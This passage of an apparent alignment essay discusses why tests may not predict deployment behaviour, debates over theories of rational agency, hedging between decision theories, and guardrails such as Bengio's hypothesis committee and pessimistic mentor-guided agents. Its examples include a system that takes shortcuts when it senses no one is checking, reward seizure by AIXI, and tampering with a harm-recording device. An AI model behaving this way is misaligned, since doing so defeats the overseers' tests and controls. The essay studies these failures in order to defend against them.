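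He illustrates this with a system that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One possible system always avoids the lava. Another behaves identically in every test because it follows the safe path when it sees guardrails, but it takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't see them.

This theorem depends mainly on the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Like the argument from underdetermination, it should worry us mainly when we have some reason to take the rival hypothesis seriously. We have no such reason to suspect that a system will arbitrarily stop behaving well in the year 2100, but we do have reason to suspect that it will take shortcuts when there are signs that nobody is checking, because training can reward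 that behavior.

The tests still provide evidence about situations like the ones they cover. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from some population of cases, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases from that population. The theorem doesn't affect this inference, but it becomes relevant when the system faces cases from outside that population.

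Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and real use. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the amount of information that the system's observations give it about which setting it is in, then

V ≤ √(2I),

where I is in nats and the two settings are equally likely beforehand. In the lava example, the guardrails provide about 0.22 nats, so the probability of taking the shortcut can differ by at most 66 percentage points. The actual difference for the second system is 50 points.

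This gives developers a reason to make tests as realistic as possible, but even small clues that a system is being tested allow large differences in behavior. With only 0.01 nats of information, a system could still be up to 14 percentage points more likely to take a catastrophic action in real use than in tests. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points, developers would have to reduce the information to half a millionth of a nat. Some clues are also hard to remove. For example, no safe test can fully reproduce a situation in which a system could really take control of its own off-switch.

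### How exact a theory of rationality has to be

Some researchers doubt that theories of rational agency have any precise range. In 2018 Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum can be defined in a short equation. Biologists find fitness indispensable, but nobody can write an equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of the realist view and of ideas that seem natural to people who hold it, such as the existence of one ideal decision theory.

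We often predict people's behaviour by treating them as agents with consistent beliefs and goals. Ngo had doubts about extending this model to far more intelligent agents. He thought it might be like using Newtonian physics where relativity is more accurate, which works well except in extreme cases. Or it might be like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about space, in which case the whole approach is wrong. If the caveman comparison is right, looking for the limits of a decision theory's range won't help much, because the concepts stop making sense. Ngo later suggested that "perfect rationality" might be as meaningless as "perfect fitness".

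Demski agreed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but thought this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Models of evolution make unrealistic assumptions, such as perfectly separate generations, but biologists have built important theories on them, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. An equally rough theory of agency would still be worth having. Demski added that we can be confident in a system's security without an accurate model of its attackers, if the argument for its security rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely.

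Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the real issue was whether anyone could build on such a theory. Engineers build complicated things in layers, each depending on the ones below. Someone who adds two whole numbers in Python can ignore how the computer does it, because the answer is essentially always right. Shah argued that an imprecise theory can support conclusions about things directly related to it, but not many further layers. For instance, we can use evolutionary theory to predict that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, and we can explain why in a sentence, but nobody could explain a search engine that briefly in terms of the logic gates it runs on.

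If an argument has five layers, and each holds with probability 0.9 independently of the others, all five hold with probability 0.59. If each holds with probability 0.999, all five hold with probability 0.995. One reply is that good engineering doesn't require every part to work. Computers tolerate some faulty transistors because their designers know roughly how often transistors fail and allow for it. On this view, a theory needs a reliable estimate of its errors, which relativity provides for Newton's formula. Shah doubted that mathematical theories of rationality would come with error limits tight enough to be useful.

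*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, divides Shah's argument into three premises: that it is very hard to build several layers on an imprecise theory, that real AI systems are several layers above theories of rationality, and that those theories will always be imprecise. The page suggests that Demski would reject the third premise, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, would reject the first. It also notes that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to systems built without it. This seems to be the most pressing problem for current AI, since developers train neural networks without specifying a decision theory for them.

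Shah conceded that an imprecise theory becomes more valuable if developers have to get something right the first time, because they can't learn by trial and error. This fits the condition about undoing mistakes. Experiments will usually teach us more than a rough theory if we can reverse our mistakes, but otherwise a rough theory may be the best guide available, even though we would like a much better one.

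Ngo now accepts something very close to the view he used to criticise, and thinks that people should treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. His search for a scale-free theory of agency reflects this. His change of view shows that someone can hold the scepticism he expressed in 2018 and later find the project worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that such a theory exists.

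The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that ordinary decision theory might apply only to middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's theory holds for middle-sized objects but not at subatomic scales or the very largest ones. She thought very small and very big decisions might need separate treatment. In a very small decision, such as which of several identical tins to take from a shelf, you have no reason to prefer the one you take. A very big decision, such as whether to have a child, may change what you care about, so it isn't clear whether you should judge the outcome by your present values or your future ones.

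Unlike the dispute over Newcomb's problem, her suggestion concerns a limit that causal, evidential and functional decision theory may all share. They disagree about how an act is connected to its outcomes, but the usual versions of all three take the agent's utilities as given, so comparing them won't reveal this limit. The size of a decision is also harder to measure than a speed, and big decisions are often hard to reverse. An AI system choosing its successor's goals would face such a decision.

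### Showing that a plan fails and showing that it works

Cole Wyeth thinks that rough models are better suited to finding faults in alignment plans than to showing that plans will work, and he uses AIXI this way. AIXI plans to maximise its future reward, so by default it would probably seize control of whatever supplies the reward. Wyeth doesn't claim that AIXI is the true theory of agency, and it falls short of some of his own standards for a useful theory. But anyone who proposes to control a very intelligent reward-maximiser by giving it rewards has to explain why their system wouldn't do the same.

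The asymmetry is partly logical, because a single counterexample refutes a plan that is supposed to work for every capable system, whereas a proof that it works has to cover them all. Wyeth argues that to rely on such a proof, we would also have to know that the model remains accurate as intelligence increases enormously. He therefore likes models such as AIXI, which describe the limit of increasing intelligence directly. Their weakness is that they leave out how a system reaches that limit.

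A rough model can still wrongly predict that a plan will fail. Wyeth notes that AIXI explicitly plans to maximise reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward to train a system, which later carries out the behaviour it has learned. A plan that would fail with AIXI might therefore work with a trained network that has never considered seizing control of its reward. David Thorstad's objection to the shutdown theorems is similar. A rough model can refute the claim that a plan is safe for any sufficiently capable system. To show that the plan will fail for a particular system, we also need evidence that the system resembles the model.

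Developers who can't certify a plan for every future system may be able to certify a narrower claim. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten separate choices from a trusted distribution whose expected cost is 0.001 per choice, and the costs add up. Its total expected cost is then at most 10 × (0.001/0.1) = 0.1. If the trusted distribution consists of what human programmers do with a certain set of tools, the guarantee holds only while the system has those same tools. If the system were given access to a bank account, for example, developers would have to estimate the expected cost again.

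## Acting well without choosing one framework

Developers can't always limit a system to cases covered by a framework they trust. When the remaining frameworks disagree about what to do, developers can weight each framework's recommendation by its probability and by what is at stake, restrict the system to acts acceptable under every plausible framework, or test a case on which the frameworks disagree.

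### Weighting advice by credence and stakes

Suppose you face Newcomb's problem and can't decide between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) discusses hedging, which means following the theory you consider less likely if the stakes are much higher when that theory is right. In the simplest version, you multiply an act's expected value under each theory by your credence in that theory (how probable you think it is) and add the results.

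If the predictor is 99% accurate, one box is worth $990,000 by EDT's reckoning and both are worth $11,000, so taking one box gains $979,000. By CDT's reckoning, taking both gains $1,000. With a credence of c in EDT, you should take one box if

979,000c > 1,000(1 − c),

which means c must be above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure of CDT should still take one box.

Hedging between EDT and CDT can explain a choice that EDT alone can't. Suppose the transparent box holds $980,000 instead of $1,000. Under EDT, both options are then worth $990,000, so EDT gives no reason to prefer either. Under CDT, taking both boxes gains $980,000. Even if you are 90% sure of EDT, it seems clear that you should take both, since you lose nothing if EDT is right and gain a lot if it is wrong.

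Hedging requires a common unit of value, which is often missing in ethics. There is no obvious way to compare the stakes under a theory that counts lives saved with those under one that forbids using people as means. MacAskill and colleagues answer that CDT and EDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so we can give each outcome the same value under both. This is convincing for money or lives, but less so for models of corrigibility. In Nayebi's ranked utilities, doubling all five weights would double the apparent stakes without changing the system's behaviour. Before hedging between that model and another, we would have to measure the stakes in both by something outside them, such as harm to people.

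A shared scale doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose you will give your winnings to charity, the transparent box holds $10,000 and the opaque box may hold $20,000. Your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, faces the same problem with half the money and will give any winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as your charity does good. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still worth $10,000 more than taking one, but under EDT, taking one box is now worth only $4,800 more than taking both, because the harm from your twin's extra winnings cancels half the good from yours. You would need a credence in EDT of about 68% to take one box.

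A more serious objection is that theories with high stakes can dominate the decision however improbable they are. If the opaque box might hold a billion dollars, a credence in EDT of about one in a million is enough to favour taking only that box. MacAskill and colleagues accept a version of this result for altruists. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, the stakes are 8.8 lives for EDT and one for CDT, so someone with a 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes. But suppose 1,025 other people face the same choice, and your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. Under EDT, the stakes rise to 8.8 × (1 + 10.25) = 99 lives, which is just enough for a 1% credence in EDT to balance a 99% credence in CDT. The future may contain far more such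 people. In an infinite universe, on at least one leading account of how to compare infinite amounts of value, any credence in EDT above zero would be enough to favour taking one box. This should worry anyone who hedges, because nobody can estimate such small credences reliably.

You could avoid the problem by giving EDT no credence at all. The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* recommends this on the grounds that EDT clearly gets XOR blackmail wrong. But if you start out undecided between the theories, and judgements this clear are wrong one time in a hundred, your credence in EDT would fall only to 1%. That is still about ten times the credence needed to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

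The weighting rule is also a disputed framework. Some philosophers defend My Favourite Theory, the view that you should follow the theory you think most likely. If you are unsure whether to hedge, you need a further rule for weighing hedging against My Favourite Theory, then another for weighing that rule against its rivals, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. Anyone who hedges eventually has to rely on a rule they haven't weighed, though this doesn't show that hedging is wrong.

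### Requiring agreement among plausible hypotheses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows who. If we block every act that any member considers too dangerous, we will block every act that is too dangerous according to the right theory.

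Real hypotheses differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues rank them by their probability given the data and set a threshold α between 0 and 1. They keep a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. An AI system may then act only if the highest estimate of harm among the hypotheses they keep is below some limit.

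Suppose a system that maintains a hospital's computers has to deal with a faulty machine. It has three hypotheses about what else depends on the machine, and the probability of harm must not exceed 1%.

| Act | Usefulness | Harm if nothing depends on it (90% likely) | Harm if the billing system does (8%) | Harm if the patient monitors do (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the machine | 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
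| Restart the machine | 6 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Try a repair on a copy | 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With α = 0.5, only the most likely hypothesis counts, so the system replaces the machine. With α = 0.05, the billing hypothesis also counts, because 0.08/0.98 is about 0.08, and the system can only restart the machine or work on a copy. With α = 0.01, all three hypotheses count, and the system can only work on a copy. The stricter threshold reduces usefulness from 10 to 3, but if the patient monitors do depend on the machine, it also reduces the chance of harm from 40% to 0.5%. Averaging the three estimates would give restarting a 0.7% chance of harm, so a guardrail based on the average would allow it.

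Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis never leaves the committee. The committee's highest estimate of harm is then always at least the true figure. The proof works because data generated by the true hypothesis rarely lower its probability by a large factor. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

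This guarantee can require a very low threshold α. Under AIXI's weighting, a true hypothesis that takes 30 bits to state has a prior probability of about one in a billion. For 99% confidence, α would have to be below about one in 100 billion. That threshold might admit so many far-fetched hypotheses that the system could do almost nothing.

The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose the copy is still connected to the patient monitors, so that trying a repair on it is as dangerous as restarting the original. If nobody thought of this, it has probability zero, and neither a lower α nor more data will put it on the committee. Kyle Stanford's worry about theories that nobody has imagined therefore matters more here than in ordinary science, where a surprise can usually prompt a new theory before much harm is done.

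Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated game in which a player chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over hypotheses. The limit on the risk of each act matters too, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

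The committee is especially useful when two hypotheses agree on everything observed so far. Suppose a system learns about harm from a recording device. As long as the device works, "this act causes harm" and "this act causes the device to record harm" fit the data equally well. With a low enough α, both hypotheses will probably stay on the committee. If tampering with the device counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

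### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build similar caution into the agent. Their agent considers models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among those models. In the hospital example, β = 0.95 would include two hypotheses and β = 0.99 all three. Because such an agent tends not to explore, it sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, choose for it.

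They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. For any event in a class the designers fix in advance, a high enough β also makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it, so designers don't have to list the disasters they fear. The proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. Like AIXI, the agent can consider every environment a computer could simulate, which makes this assumption easy to accept but the calculations intractable.

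Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to get this caution. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent thinks there is a probability p that every future reward will be −L, its expected value is at most

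1 − (L + 1)p.

With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is therefore enough to bring in the mentor.

For a large enough L, the agent never causes a given kind of event before a mentor does. The L needed to guarantee this doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so complicated disasters are harder to rule out. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids new things even when they would be good, including feats beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same constraints, and that the mentor might be unable to stop it.

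Other researchers have studied agents that can ask for help or abstain. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm for settings where some mistakes are permanent. Its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, as does the share of steps on which it consults a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks too unfamiliar. This works only if abstaining is safe, which it may not be for a system that is already driving a car.

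In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system to estimate probabilities without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of harm too much. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But the guarantee is relative to the probabilities that the data and starting assumptions support, and these may not reflect the real hazards if a hypothesis is missing.

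### Choosing a discriminating test

Developers can sometimes reduce their uncertainty before they act by running their next test where the rival models' predictions differ most. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for designing experiments, traces this basic rule to a 1965 paper by Hunter and Reiner. According to *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018), the most popular measure for choosing such a test is mutual information, which here is how much we expect the result to reduce our uncertainty about which model is right.

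People can be poor at picking informative tests by intuition. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) scored 933 possible experiments for separating two models of how people sort objects into categories. A well-known experiment by the psychologists Medin and Schaffer ranked near the bottom third, with an expected 0.03 nats of information per participant, compared with 0.08 for the best. Medin and Schaffer had looked for and found an object that the two models would put in different categories, but the predicted difference was small and the other objects did little to separate the models. Some experiments cannot distinguish between certain rules. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) excludes experiments in which all the clues are equally reliable, because a rule that weights clues by reliability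 then makes the same choices as one that weights them equally.

An informative test may not be worth running. Suppose developers think there is an 80% chance that a system will keep its off-switch working when maintenance interferes with its task. Releasing the system is worth 10 if it will and −30 if it won't, and holding it back is worth 0. Without a test, they should release it, for an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. They could run one of three tests, each of which is as accurate for systems that will keep the switch working as for systems that won't.

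| Test | Accuracy | Information (bits) | Value of the result | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long simulation | 90% | 0.36 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| One-day trial | 70% | 0.08 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Short questionnaire | 55% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The system has a 0.56 probability of being safe and passing the one-day trial, and a 0.06 probability of being unsafe and passing it. Releasing the system only if it passes is worth 5.6 − 1.8 = 3.8, which is 1.8 more than releasing it without a test. The questionnaire is worthless because the developers would release the system even if it failed. The simulation is the most informative test, but the trial has the highest net value.

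So we should look for a case on which the frameworks disagree sharply, estimate how much better our decision would be once we knew the result, and subtract the resources the test would use and any harm it might do. If a system can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, even a test that uses no resources may be worth nothing. We should also check what we would learn from a test. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) separates information about which family of models is right from information about the adjustable numbers within each family. Only the first kind helps us choose between rival frameworks.

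Testing only where the surviving frameworks disagree could miss an error they all share, so it is also worth running a few tests in unfamiliar cases where they all make the same confident prediction. A failed prediction would count against all of them and might reveal a missing hypothesis before a guardrail has to rely on these frameworks. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a measure of how well an experiment can detect a mismatch between a model and reality.

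### Normative and descriptive frameworks

Tests suit descriptive frameworks, which predict what will happen. If a test would be too dangerous or the system might recognise it, a sensible fallback is for the system to act only when the plausible hypotheses agree, especially if a mistake would be permanent and the system can safely do nothing.

Neither testing nor requiring agreement works well for normative frameworks, which tell an agent what it ought to do. Supporters of CDT and EDT already agree on the winnings in Newcomb's problem, so a test can't settle their dispute. Requiring agreement fails because each of the two acts is wrong under one of the theories. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, since it covers only hypotheses that assign probabilities to data. Hedging is the best of the three procedures here, provided that the theories share a scale of value and the result isn't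 decided by a theory held with tiny credence.

Arguments can still change our credences in normative frameworks, and hedging lets us put a value on those arguments. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. In the problem with the cure, someone with equal credence in CDT and EDT would take one box if they didn't have the book. The book would have a 50% chance of changing their mind, which would save one more life according to CDT. An expected gain of half a life is obviously worth $5, yet neither theory on its own recommends buying the book, because someone certain of either theory would already know what to do.

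Many alignment questions have both a descriptive and a normative part. Whether a system is goal-directed depends partly on the definition we adopt, but the stakes depend on what we do about it. If extra monitoring loses 1 unit of value and failing to monitor a goal-directed system loses 50, monitoring is worthwhile whenever the definitions that count the system as goal-directed have a combined credence above 2%. Engineers can test whether a driverless car will stop when a toddler presses the off-switch, but not whether it should. They could hedge between the model of corrigibility on which the car should obey and the one on which it should drive on, or look for an option acceptable under both, such as pulling over safely and calling an adult.
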